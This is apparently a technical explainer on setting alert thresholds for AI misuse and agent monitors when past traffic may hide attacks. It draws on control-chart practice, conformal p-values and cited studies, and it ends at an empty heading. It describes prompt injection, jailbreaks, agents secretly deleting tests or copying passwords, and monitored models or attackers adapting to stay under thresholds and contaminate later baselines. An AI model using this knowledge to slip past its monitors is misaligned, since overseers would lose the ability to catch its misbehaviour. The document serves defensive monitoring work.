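# Setting AI monitor thresholds when the calibration baseline may already contain attacks

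## How alert thresholds are set from past traffic

An AI monitor is software that reads the messages people send to an AI system, the system's replies, or its actions, and gives each item a suspicion score. When a score passes a fixed threshold, the monitor raises an alert, and the operator can block the reply, end the session or send the record to a human reviewer. Operators often choose the threshold by running the monitor on past records, called the baseline, and picking a score that only a small share of them exceed.

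That procedure assumes the past records are ordinary, but some of them may not be. A log of last month's traffic can contain misuse that nobody noticed, misbehaviour by the AI system, or records that an attacker planted to mislead the monitor. Statisticians call such records contamination. High-scoring contamination tends to push the threshold up, so that later attacks score below it. Much of the useful theory comes from factory engineers, who began in the 1920s to set alarm limits for a production process from its past output and had to ask whether the machines had been working properly at the time.

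### Misuse monitors and agent monitors

Some monitors are meant to catch people who misuse or attack an AI system. A user may ask a chatbot for help with a weapon, or split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. In an attack known as prompt injection, an outsider may hide an instruction in an email or web page, which an AI agent (a language model that calls tools and works through a task in many steps) then reads and follows. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 agent transcripts around split-up requests and prompt injections, along with harmless transcripts for comparison.

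Other monitors guard against the agent itself. A coding agent might quietly delete a failing test, or copy a password that nobody asked it to touch. Pramod and colleagues point out that an untrustworthy agent can do harm only through its actions, while an outside attacker also leaves messages for the monitor to read. Only some users misuse a system, but a single model may have produced every record in an agent's log, so misbehavior typical of that model could appear throughout the baseline.

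A text monitor is a second language model that reads the transcript. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the monitored model, and it takes far less compute to run. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters that scores every token, or word fragment, as the model processes it. Both kinds of monitor produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to trigger an alert. More elaborate decision rules exist, but a comparison of several in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found one calibrated threshold to be simple and effective, although a monitor can be no better than the score it uses.

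### Scores, errors and the alarm unit

Suppose a chat service handles 100,000 benign conversations and 20 attacks in a day. Its monitor scores each conversation from 0 to 1 and flags those that score above 0.90, a threshold set by the operator. It flags 100 benign conversations and 15 attacks. The false-positive rate is the fraction of benign conversations flagged, which is 0.1%. The catch rate is the fraction of attacks flagged, which is 75%. Raising the threshold to 0.97 might reduce the false alarms to 50 and the catches to 11. Because moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, the operator can only reduce both with a score that better separates attacks from benign conversations.

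The example counts one alert per conversation, which makes the conversation the alarm unit. An operator could also count alerts per message or per agent task, so a false-positive rate is hard to interpret unless its unit is stated. If a monitor checks a harmless task *n* times, and each check independently has probability *p* of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies this formula to a 5% rate per check. Five checks give a false alarm on 22.6% of harmless tasks, ten checks on 40.1%, and twenty on 64.2%. Checks within one task are rarely independent, and without that assumption the rate for ten checks can lie anywhere between 5% and 50%.

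Alfano and colleagues calibrate on whole traces, each the full record of one session, because a single false flag can interrupt an otherwise benign session. They start with separate thresholds for the user's requests and for the model's assistance, then shift both by the same amount until the probe flags at most 5% of the benign traces in their validation set. At that setting, the probe catches 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test data.

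### Two readings of a flag budget

The target flag rate, α, is the fraction of traffic that an operator designs the threshold to flag. But which traffic? An operator may want at most 0.1% of *benign* conversations to raise an alert, so as to spare honest users. Or the operator may want at most 0.1% of *all* conversations to raise one, because the review team can read only so many in a day. If ε is the fraction of records that are attacks, a simple sum connects the two:

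flag rate on all traffic = (1 − ε) × false-positive rate + ε × catch rate

In the hypothetical service, the monitor flags 115 of 100,020 conversations. That is 0.115% of all traffic, compared with 0.1% of benign traffic, a difference few operators would notice.

Pramod and colleagues state their budget on benign traffic, and they argue that the two readings coincide in deployment because misuse is rare and benign traces make up most of the flags. This assumption is safe at the 10% budget in their benchmark but much less safe at the smaller budgets of a large public service. If attacks on the invented service rise from 20 to 200, still only one conversation in 500, and the threshold and catch rate stay the same, the monitor flags 100 benign conversations and 150 attacks. The flag rate on all traffic is then 0.25%, two and a half times the false-positive rate, and most of the alerts are correct.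 The two readings coincide only when attacks' share of traffic is small compared with α, which is a much stronger condition than attacks being rare in traffic overall.

Contamination may violate that condition, and the operator cannot tell from a raw log whether it has. The operator can see how many records score above a given value, but not how many of those are false alarms and how many are attacks. Setting the threshold at the score that 0.1% of the log exceeds therefore enforces the all-traffic budget, and the operator needs an assumption about ε to convert it into a budget on benign traffic. Pramod and colleagues avoid this problem because they constructed their benign traces and know which ones they are.

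### Why operators calibrate on real traffic

One reason operators don't avoid this risk by using test conversations they wrote themselves is that the same threshold behaves differently on different material. Alfano and colleagues' probe, set to flag 5% of benign validation traces, flagged 5.44% of the benign traces in their main test set but only 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions from another source. With that threshold, a company whose customers mostly write code would have flagged about a ninth as much benign traffic as it intended, and would have missed attacks that a lower threshold could have caught.

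The other reason is the amount of data needed. A small α concerns the extreme top of the score distribution, where a small sample has few or no scores. Suppose an operator places the threshold at the highest of *m* benign scores and wants to be 95% sure that no more than a fraction α of new benign units will exceed it. The chance that all *m* scores miss the top fraction α is (1 − α)ᵐ, which must be 5% or less. For α = 5%, Gao gives a minimum of 59 independent benign units. The same formula gives minimums of 2,995 units at α = 0.1% and 5,990 at α = 0.05%. In one of Gao's tests, on agents working in web applications, only 23 independent benign units were available. This was too few even for α = 10%, so the rule did not set a threshold.

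Labelling thousands of long agent sessions by hand is slow and expensive, while a busy service logs that many in minutes. However, the formula requires all *m* units to be benign and independent, and logged traffic is not guaranteed to be either.

Developers who use real traffic usually count it as benign. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's probes against cyber misuse. They include user traffic, with personal details removed, in the data on which a probe should never fire. They choose thresholds that minimise a weighted sum of the false-alarm and missed-attack rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in this kind of data. The assumption that the traffic is benign is probably close to true for cyber attacks, since few users attempt them. But if the traffic contains a real attack and the probe catches it,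 the calculation treats the catch as a false alarm, which pushes the threshold up.

### A production figure: 0.05%

Anthropic has published the best-documented flag rate from a live service. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The system looks for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier. The system then uses a weighted combination of the two scores to decide whether to flag the exchange. In a trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries.

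For the earlier, experimental systems, the paper gives an explicit rule, which was to set the deciding classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For the production system, it gives the weights in the combined score but no rule for the threshold, so readers cannot tell whether 0.05% was a target or an outcome. It also does not report whether the flagged queries were sorted into attacks and false alarms. It defines the 0.05% as "the proportion of queries refused", which makes it a flag rate on all traffic, although an appendix calls the corresponding 0.1% on WildChat a false-positive rate.

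The 0.05% figure is a conservative estimate of the burden on honest users. If the classifier flags attacks at a higher rate than ordinary queries, the earlier calculation shows that the true false-positive rate is at most 0.05%, and lower still if any of the flagged queries were real attacks. The figure becomes risky only when someone uses it as a target and tunes a new threshold until it flags 0.05% of a log that contains an unknown number of attacks.

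WildChat shows how mixed real traffic can be. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, collected about a million conversations by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to be recorded. At least one of two automatic toxicity classifiers flagged 10.46% of user turns. The seven most prominent jailbreak prompts appear 9,845 times. That is nearly 0.4% of the 2.6 million turns, or almost four times the share of WildChat that Cunningham and colleagues wanted to flag. The comparison is rough, and the mixed data may well be harmless to their threshold, because most of the toxic material is sexual and a classifier for weapons questions has no particular reason to score it highly. The same data would cause more trouble for a general jailbreak monitor. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set thresholds to flag 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts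 described as benign. Cunningham and colleagues refer only to WildChat.

A public collection also only approximates the traffic from a company's own users. Two of Anthropic's experimental systems were both set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic.

### The control-chart vocabulary

Industrial process control has names for most of these ideas. Walter Shewhart drew up the first control chart in 1924 and described the method in a book in 1931. An engineer measures a feature of a product at intervals, plots the values in time order, and draws control limits above and below the average. Points inside the limits reflect common causes, the ordinary variation of a process that is running as it should. A point outside them suggests an assignable cause, a specific problem that an engineer could find and remove, such as a worn tool. Engineers usually set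 the limits three standard errors on either side of the mean (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024, *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*).

If the plotted values follow a normal distribution, each point from a stable process has a 0.0027 probability of falling outside those limits. The average run length is the mean number of samples until the chart signals. For independent samples from a stable process, it is 1/0.0027, or about 370. Researchers commonly design charts for a run length of 370 or 200 while the process is stable, though Zwetsloot and colleagues would prefer them to weigh the consequences of false alarms against those of missed alarms in each application.

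The work has two phases. Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues describe the first in *An Overview of Phase I Analysis for Process Improvement and Monitoring*. In Phase I, the engineer looks for assignable causes in a fixed set of past data, removes the data they affected, and estimates the limits from what remains. In Phase II, the engineer checks new data against those limits as the data arrive. Run length has no meaning in Phase I because the data set is fixed, so engineers instead use the probability of at least one false signal in the whole set. For known limits and independent points, the formula is the one Gao applies to agent tasks. With thirty points and limits at three standard errors, that probability is 7.8%.

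Most published research concerns Phase II and assumes a clean Phase I sample, but Shewhart wrote in 1939 that in most practical cases "the most difficult job of all is to choose the sample" on which the limits are based.

| Control-chart term | In a factory | For an AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Ordinary variation in the product | The spread of scores over benign traffic |
| Assignable cause | A worn tool, a bad batch of material | An attack, or misbehaviour by the agent |
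| Phase I | Study of past output to set limits | Study of the baseline to set the threshold |
| Control limit | Usually three standard errors from the mean | The threshold, usually a high percentile of the scores |
| Phase II | Checking new output against the limits | Scoring live traffic against the threshold |
| Average run length | Samples before the chart signals | Alarm units before the monitor raises an alert |

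Some of these matches are closer than others. There is no reason to expect suspicion scores to follow a normal distribution, so the 0.0027 false-alarm rate does not carry over. For data that are clearly not normal, Zwetsloot and colleagues advise setting limits from percentiles of the distribution, as AI operators already do. Run length is also a poor fit. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that it suits a production line that stops at each signal, but a chat service does not stop. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the run length is 2,000 benign queries, which a large service may handle in seconds, so the operator cares about the number of alerts per day instead.

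A more basic problem is that a process counts as in control when its variation is stable, and stable traffic can still contain attacks. If one conversation in 500 has been an attack every week for a year, the weekly flag rate stays flat, and in Shewhart's terms the attacks have become part of the common-cause variation. An engineer can also open the machine and find the worn tool, whereas a reviewer who reads a conversation about network security often cannot tell whether the user was defending the network or attacking it.

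Most importantly, attackers adapt to the monitor, whereas a worn drill bit in a factory keeps wearing the same way after an engineer moves a control limit. An attacker whose request is blocked rewrites it and tries again. During testing of Anthropic's production system, hired attackers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt. With agent monitors, the monitored model itself could be what adapts, and Alfano and colleagues leave open whether their probe would work against a model that deliberately evades it. Adaptation also contaminates later baselines, because attackers who have learned to stay just under the current threshold raise no alerts, and their records enter the next baseline as ordinary traffic.

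## How attacks in the baseline move the threshold

A log of past traffic combines two populations. A fraction 1 − ε of the records are benign and a fraction ε are attacks, but the operator sees only one set of scores. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, use this mixture to describe training data with unnoticed anomalies in it.Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the score that exactly a fraction α of the log exceeds. That fixes the flag rate on the whole log at α, so the earlier flag-rate sum, with *f* for the false-positive rate and *c* for the catch rate, becomes

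α = (1 − ε)*f* + ε*c*

Every attack above the threshold uses up part of α and leaves less of it for benign records. Solving for the false-positive rate gives

*f* = (α − ε*c*) / (1 − ε)

The operator does not know *c*, but it must lie between 0 and 1. If the threshold catches none of the attacks, *f* equals α/(1 − ε). If it catches all of them, *f* equals (α − ε)/(1 − ε). When ε is larger than α that last value is negative, which means that the attacks cannot all fit above the threshold, and the lowest possible *f* is zero. So

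max(0, (α − ε)/(1 − ε)) ≤ *f* ≤ α/(1 − ε)

The catch rate has a limit too. Flagged attacks make up a fraction ε*c* of the log, and flagged records of all kinds make up only α, so

*c* ≤ α/ε

This limit matters only when ε is larger than α, since otherwise it is at least 100%. It holds for the attacks in the baseline and for later attacks whose scores follow the same distribution. Later attacks that tend to score lower will fall below the threshold more often.

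Attacks in the baseline can lower the catch rate far more than they can raise the false-positive rate. With α = 0.1% and ε = 5%, the false-positive rate cannot exceed 0.105% and the catch rate cannot exceed 2%, whatever the attacks look like. An operator who sets the threshold at a percentile of a contaminated log is therefore likely to miss attacks, but unlikely to flag honest users much more often than planned.

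If the baseline contains attacks and the monitor flags them more often than benign records, the true false-positive rate is below α, as with Anthropic's 0.05% figure. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) point out in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* that a flag rate of α on possibly contaminated data equals the true false-positive rate only if there is no contamination or the classifier is guessing at random. Contamination does not change the monitor's scores, so it does not affect how well the monitor can tell attacks from benign records. It only leads the operator to pick a different trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks than intended.

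Patra and Ben Taieb note that research on contaminated anomaly detection usually tests values of ε from 0 to 20%, and that the median share of anomalies in 57 benchmark datasets is 5%. Attacks on a public chat service are probably much rarer, but such a service also uses a much smaller α, and the limit on the catch rate depends only on the ratio α/ε. For agents, both numbers can be larger. Pramod and colleagues mention earlier work on untrusted agents in which reviewers could audit 2% of the agent's runs. If such an agent misbehaved in 10% of the runs in its baseline, a threshold that flagged 2% of that baseline could catch at most a fifth of the misbehaviour.

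An operator who knows something about ε and the catch rate can narrow the range for the false-positive rate *f*. Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, prove the tightest possible bounds for a ranked list with a known fraction of hidden positives, given limits on the share of those positives above the cut. Suppose α = 0.1%, ε = 0.05%, and the operator is confident that the monitor catches between 70% and 90% of attacks. Then *f* is between 0.055% and 0.065%. Claesen and colleagues estimate the catch rate from known positives, which they assume are a random sample of all positives. That assumption is doubtful here because the monitor itself flagged many of the attacks an operator knows about, so estimates based on them will put the catch rate too high and the false-positive rate too low.

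### A million conversations

Suppose an operator has a log of one million conversations and sets α = 0.1%, so the threshold flags 1,000 of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every attack scores higher than every benign conversation.

| Attacks in the baseline | Benign conversations flagged | Attacks flagged | False-positive rate | Catch rate on later attacks of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
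| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 0.05% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 10% |

With 500 attacks in the log, half of the flags go to benign users, and the threshold rises from the 1,000th-highest benign score to the 500th-highest. The monitor still flags every attack of the kind already in the log, but it now misses subtler attacks that score between those two values, which it would have flagged with a clean baseline.

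With 1,000 attacks, the threshold happens to fall between the two populations, and the monitor makes no errors on traffic of this kind. With 2,000, the attacks exceed the budget, so the monitor flags no benign users but misses half the attacks. The operator would have trouble noticing this, because the monitor flags exactly 0.1% of the log in every row of the table. Reading some of the flagged conversations might even reassure the operator, since every alert would be a real attack.

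Real benign and attack scores overlap, but attacks in the baseline still raise the threshold and lower the catch rate. Suppose benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attack scores are normally distributed with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. With a clean baseline, the threshold for α = 0.1% is 3.09, and the monitor catches 82% of attacks. If 500 of the million baseline scores come from attacks, the threshold rises to about 3.23 and the catch rate falls to 78%. With 2,000 attacks, the threshold rises to about 4.03 and the catch rate falls to 49%, just under the limit of 50%.

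Coarse scores can reduce the catch rate much further. Many language-model monitors rate suspicion on a scale from 1 to 10, so many records share a score. If all 2,000 attacks score 10 and no benign conversation does, flagging every 10 would flag 0.2% of the log, twice the budget. The only threshold within the budget flags nothing, so the catch rate drops to zero instead of 50%. Benign records can also fill the top score. Pramod and colleagues built one monitor that gave its highest score to about a quarter of benign traces, so no threshold that flagged anything could meet even their 10% budget. An operator who finds too many top scores in an unlabelled log cannot tell from the scores alone whether the monitor scores benign records too high or the log contains many attacks.

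### Limits at the mean plus three standard deviations

Engineers using the control-chart approach would calculate the limit from the baseline's mean and standard deviation. Attacks in the baseline move this limit differently, because the mean and standard deviation depend on how high the attacks score as well as how many there are.

Take the same normal distributions, with benign scores at N(0,1) and attacks at N(4,1), and let attacks make up 5% of the baseline. A clean baseline has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the limit is 3. About 84% of attacks score above it, as do 0.135% of benign records. The contaminated baseline has these values:

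- mean = 0.05 × 4 = 0.2
- variance = 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 4² = 1.76
- standard deviation = √1.76 ≈ 1.327
- limit = 0.2 + 3 × 1.327 ≈ 4.18

The 1 in the variance is the ordinary spread within each population, and the other term comes from the distance between their means. The new limit is slightly above the average attack, so the catch rate falls from about 84% to 43%. The false-positive rate also falls, from 0.135% to about 0.0015%. Most of the increase in the limit comes from the standard deviation, since three standard deviations grow by almost 1 while the mean rises by 0.2.

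Statisticians call this masking. Outliers widen the limits until they, or others like them, escape detection. Blatant attacks in the baseline can hide subtler ones. If the attacks that make up 5% of the baseline have an average score of 10 instead of 4, the limit rises to about 7.7. The monitor still catches 99% of attacks that score around 10, but almost none of those that score around 4.

At a contamination rate of 10%, the monitor catches fewer than half of the attacks, however blatant they are. If the attacks score *d* above the benign records on average, the limit is 0.1*d* + 3√(1 + 0.09*d*²). The square root is larger than 0.3*d*, so the limit is larger than 0.1*d* + 0.9*d* = *d*, and the average attack falls below it.

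Low-scoring attacks can raise this limit as well. If 5% of the baseline consists of attacks whose scores follow N(−4,1), the mean drops to −0.2, but the standard deviation grows as much as before, so the limit still rises from 3 to about 3.78.

A percentile limit can do worse than one based on the mean. Suppose the operator had instead chosen the score that 0.135% of the baseline exceeds, which gives the same limit of 3 on clean data. If attacks make up 5% of the baseline and their scores follow N(4,1), that percentile moves to about 5.9, and the catch rate cannot exceed 0.135/5, or 2.7%. The percentile does worse here because attacks outnumber the records allowed above the limit by 37 to 1. It does better when there are few attacks but they score extremely high, because a single record can shift a percentile by only one place in the ranking but can shift a mean by any amount. Limits based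 on medians resist both problems better, provided that most of the baseline is benign.

### Conformal p-values

The sums so far treat the baseline as large enough that sampling error does not matter. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that give guarantees for samples of any size, without assuming a shape for the score distribution. In this setting it amounts to ranking a new record against the baseline. If *n* is the number of baseline records, the conformal p-value of a new record is

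*p* = (1 + number of baseline records that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

The monitor flags a record if *p* ≤ α. With 9,999 baseline records and α = 0.1%, it flags a record if at most nine baseline records score at least as high, because (1 + 9)/10,000 = 0.001. This is a percentile threshold with a small correction for sample size. The smallest possible p-value with *n* baseline records is 1/(*n* + 1), so a monitor with fewer than 999 baseline records could never flag anything at this α.

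If the baseline is clean, a new benign record raises an alert with probability at most α. When the baseline records and the new one come independently from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing in the top fraction α is at most α. This guarantee is an average over possible baselines, so a particular baseline can still give a higher rate.

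Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out what happens when some baseline records are outliers, which here means attacks. Their Lemma 2.2 concerns a baseline of *n*₀ benign records and *n*₁ attacks. For a new benign record,

P(*p* ≤ α) ≤ α − [*n*₁/(*n*₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − E[F̂₁(Q̂)])

The left side is the false-positive rate, the probability that the monitor flags a benign record. On the right, α is the rate that a clean baseline would guarantee, and the rest is a correction. The factor *n*₁/(*n*₀ + 1) is roughly the number of attacks per benign record in the baseline. Q̂ is the threshold computed from the contaminated baseline. F̂₁(Q̂) is the fraction of the baseline's attacks that the monitor misses because they score at or below that threshold. E is the average over possible baselines.

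One minus the fraction missed is the catch rate on the baseline's own attacks. If *c* now stands for the average of that rate, the lemma becomes easier to read:

false-positive rate ≤ α − [*n*₁/(*n*₀ + 1)] × (*c* − α)

The mixture equation has the same form as the lemma when written as *f* = α − [ε/(1 − ε)] × (*c* − α), so the lemma is its finite-sample counterpart. The proof resembles the one for clean data. At most α(*n* + 1) places in the combined ranking are above the threshold. Attacks occupy some of these places, and benign records fill the rest. The new record is equally likely to rank anywhere among the *n*₀ + 1 benign records, so dividing the number of places left for benign records by *n*₀ + 1 gives the bound.

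In the example where a million conversations include 500 attacks and every attack scores above the threshold, the lemma bounds the false-positive rate at 0.05%. With 2,000 attacks, half of them above the threshold, the bound is practically zero. Both bounds agree with the table.

#### When the test becomes conservative

Statisticians call a test conservative if it raises fewer false alarms than it is allowed to. By the lemma, a contaminated baseline makes the test conservative whenever *c* is larger than α. This is a weak requirement, since at α = 0.1% the threshold only has to catch more than one in a thousand of the baseline's attacks. Bashari and colleagues expect the requirement to hold if the detector is reasonably accurate and nobody has chosen the outliers to defeat it, and their experiments on real data mostly support this.

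The word "conservative" should not reassure someone responsible for catching attacks, because the guarantee covers only false alarms. The test meets that guarantee by raising the threshold, which lowers the catch rate. In the example with 2,000 attacks, the test is as conservative as it could be, with no false alarms, but it misses half of the attacks.

*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) applies the same p-values to particle collisions, where traces of a new particle may leak into reference data meant to contain only background. Replacing some background events in the reference data with signal events that score at least as high can only increase the number of reference events above any given score, so it can only increase the p-value of a new event. In the paper's simulation, 5% contamination cut the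 false-alarm rate from a nominal 5% to about 0.9%. Araz and Spannowsky describe this as failing safe, though it loses some sensitivity. That view is reasonable in physics, where a false alarm is a false discovery, but for an AI monitor the loss of sensitivity is the dangerous part because it means missing more attacks.

#### When low-scoring attacks raise false alarms

If *c* is smaller than α, the correction changes sign and the bound rises above α. This happens when attacks tend to score lower than benign records, at least near the top of the range. The attacks then enlarge the baseline, but few of them score above the threshold, so the threshold moves down and more benign records exceed it.

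Such attacks are plausible if a monitor measures the wrong thing. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors that score the content of a conversation rather than the agent's actions. Their AUC on prompt injections was 0.52, meaning a random attack outscored a random benign trace only 52% of the time. A monitor that weak may well rank attacks below benign traces near the threshold. An attacker who can choose how records score could also cause this deliberately.

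Low-scoring attacks raise the false-positive rate only slightly at ordinary contamination rates. Even if every attack scores below the threshold, the rate rises only from α to about α/(1 − ε), so these attacks would need to make up half of the baseline to double it. The more serious problem is that the monitor misses nearly all of these attacks, for reasons unrelated to the threshold.

### When the baseline also changes the scores

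All of these bounds assume that a record's score doesn't depend on what the baseline contains. Araz and Spannowsky warn that their argument fails if contamination affects the detector's training as well as the reference scores. Attacks in the baseline can also change the scores from monitors that measure how far new traffic lies from past traffic.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind, built to detect people who send a language model large numbers of queries to train a copy of it. The monitor checks queries in windows of 1,500 and raises any alarm for the window as a whole. It turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the distance between the window and samples from a pool of past queries. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the distances between samples from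 the pool. Liu and colleagues then added attack queries to the pool and recalculated the threshold.

| Attack queries in the reference pool | Benign windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack queries flagged | Windows with 10% attack queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

At 1% contamination, the false-positive rate stays the same and the monitor misses more of the most diluted attacks. At 5%, the monitor fails badly on both attacks and benign traffic. It flags 62.7% of benign windows, although the mixture bound for a threshold at the 95th percentile is 5.3%. The pool now resembles a window with 5% attack queries, so the monitor treats such windows as normal and clean traffic as strange. At 10% contamination, it treats windows with 10% attack queries as normal.

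The mixture bound fails here because the attacks are spread through the whole pool. Nearly every sample used to set the threshold contains some attack queries, so there are too few benign samples to limit how far the threshold moves. The attacks also change the score of every new window. An operator should find out whether the baseline affects only the threshold or also the scores. Recalibrating changes scores that measure distance from past traffic, but not scores from a classifier or probe with fixed weights.

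### A frozen threshold or a review quota

An operator can avoid setting a threshold from old data by giving reviewers a quota, such as the 1,000 highest-scoring conversations each day. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a similar scheme for choosing which of a language model's answers to review. When review capacity is fixed, only the order of the scores matters, so they need no calibration. Attacks in the baseline cannot affect which conversations a quota selects, as long as the baseline was not used to produce the scores.

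Attacks in current traffic can still affect the quota method, because they compete with one another for the reviewers' time. The table compares the two methods for a day with a million conversations, again assuming that every attack outscores every benign conversation. The frozen threshold flagged 0.1% of its baseline of a million records, and the quota is 1,000 conversations.

| Attacks in the baseline | Attacks today | Frozen threshold: alerts | Frozen threshold: attacks caught | Quota: attacks caught |
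|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,020 | 20 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 20 | about 10 | about 10 | 20 |
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,998 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose a wave of 2,000 attacks got into the baseline and then ended. The frozen threshold stays high, so on a day with 20 attacks it misses about half of them, even though the reviewers have time for another 990 conversations. The quota catches all 20. If the wave instead arrives today and the baseline is clean, the frozen threshold catches every attack but produces three times the planned number of alerts. The quota misses half the attacks because the reviewers run out of time.

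If attacks continue at the rate they had in the baseline, the two methods flag about the same number of conversations and miss about the same number of attacks. This case is the hardest to notice because the number of alerts matches what the operator planned. A quota does not solve the problem either, though reviewers would find that every conversation they read was an attack, which is a good sign that the quota is too small.

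Frozen thresholds also go wrong when the baseline contains no attacks, because traffic changes. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), thresholds set on early weeks fired on 12% of later attack-free weeks instead of the intended 1%. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a milder case from security alerts. Thresholds chosen on three test environments to allow ten false positives a day kept most of their catch rate on seven others, but false positives exceeded the limit slightly on average and by more on some days. The study also simulated analysts who reviewed the highest-scoring cases each day, which keeps the workload fixed. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) also favours reviewing alerts from the highest score down until time runs out, because thresholds set by hand usually produce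 too many alerts or too few.

However, a quota requires ranking the day's records before anyone reviews them. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) replayed the output of an intrusion detector under a rolling limit of ten alerts, processed in two-hour blocks. The limit discarded both alerts that belonged to a real attack, because alerts from earlier blocks had already filled the queue. Raising the limit recovered them. This was a single episode, and on another dataset a limit of ten kept both attack campaigns while a limit of five lost both. Still, a limit that fills in order of arrival gives none of the protection of a full ranking, and waiting for that ranking delays the response.

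A quota can also make reviewers spend effort where there is little to find. *PixSim* (2026), a simulation of a bank's fraud desk, compared a rule that flags a fixed share of recent scores with one based on a fixed probability of fraud. With a good scoring model, the fixed-share rule did worse on average in every scenario, partly because more of its alerts expired before an analyst reached them. It did better only when the scoring model saturated, which made its probabilities uninformative.

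For an AI service, the choice between a quota and a threshold depends largely on what a flag does. If a flag sends a conversation to a reviewer, a quota wastes some of the reviewer's time on days with few attacks. If it blocks a reply, a quota of 1,000 would block replies to about 1,000 honest users on a day without attacks. A service that blocks replies as they happen also can't wait for the day's ranking, so it still needs a threshold set in advance.

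## Removing suspicious records from the baseline

One remedy for a contaminated baseline is to find the attacks in it and delete them before setting the threshold. Control-chart engineers have a standard routine for this in Phase I, the study of past data. As Jones-Farmer and colleagues describe it, the engineer takes these steps:

1. Calculate trial limits from all the past data.
2. Investigate every point outside the limits.
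3. If the investigation finds a cause and someone removes it from the process, delete the point.
4. Recalculate the limits from the remaining data, and repeat until the data look like the output of a stable process.

Shiau and Sun (2009) point out in *A New Strategy for Phase I Analysis in SPC* that when the investigation finds no cause, nobody can know whether to keep the point or discard it, and that many practitioners discard it to be safe. If fixing a cause changes the process, the engineer has to collect new data and start again. An AI operator who found misbehaviour in a log and retrained the model would have to do the same, because the new model's ordinary traffic might score differently.

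### Two rounds on the 5% example

As in the earlier baseline, benign scores follow N(0,1), attacks follow N(4,1) and make up 5% of the records, and the limit is the mean plus three standard deviations. We also assume that investigators recognise every attack they read and delete only attacks.

| Stage | Limit | Original attacks still in the baseline | Catch rate on new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
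| Before any deletion | 4.18 | 100% | 43% |
| After one round | 3.51 | 57% | 69% |
| After two rounds | 3.22 | 31% | 78% |
| After many rounds | about 3.11 | 19% | 81% |
| Clean baseline | 3.00 | 0% | 84% |

In the first round, the highest-scoring attacks raise the limit so much that 57% of the attacks fall below it. Deleting the attacks above the limit lowers it and exposes more attacks in the second round. The process never reaches the clean limit, because some attacks score below 3 and are never investigated. In a log of a million records, investigators would also have to read about 34,600 in the first two rounds, nearly all of them attacks.

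When contamination is heavier, the routine removes very few of the attacks. If attacks make up 20% of the same baseline, the first limit is 6.46, and only 0.7% of the attacks exceed it. Deleting those lowers the limit to 6.42, and further rounds lower it only to about 6.41, with more than 99% of the attacks still in the baseline. An engineer who followed the steps correctly would still conclude that the remaining data were clean.

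Cabana and Lillo describe the same weakness in *Robust Multivariate Control Chart based on Shrinkage for Individual Observations*. Repeated deletion can remove a few very extreme points but misses moderate outliers, so they prefer estimators that outliers barely affect. In simulations from *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), masking was worse when the outliers were close together. This matters for AI monitors because many users may copy the same jailbreak prompt and get nearly the same score.

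Shiau and Sun measured masking in a million simulated data sets per setting, each with 30 samples of five items. When 3 of the 30 samples came from a process whose mean had shifted by 1.2 standard deviations, the routine found 28% of the shifted samples. When 12 came from that process, it found only 8%. Even limits based on perfect knowledge of the stable process would find only about 38%, so masking explains a small part of the misses with 3 shifted samples and about a third of them with 12.

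### Swamping

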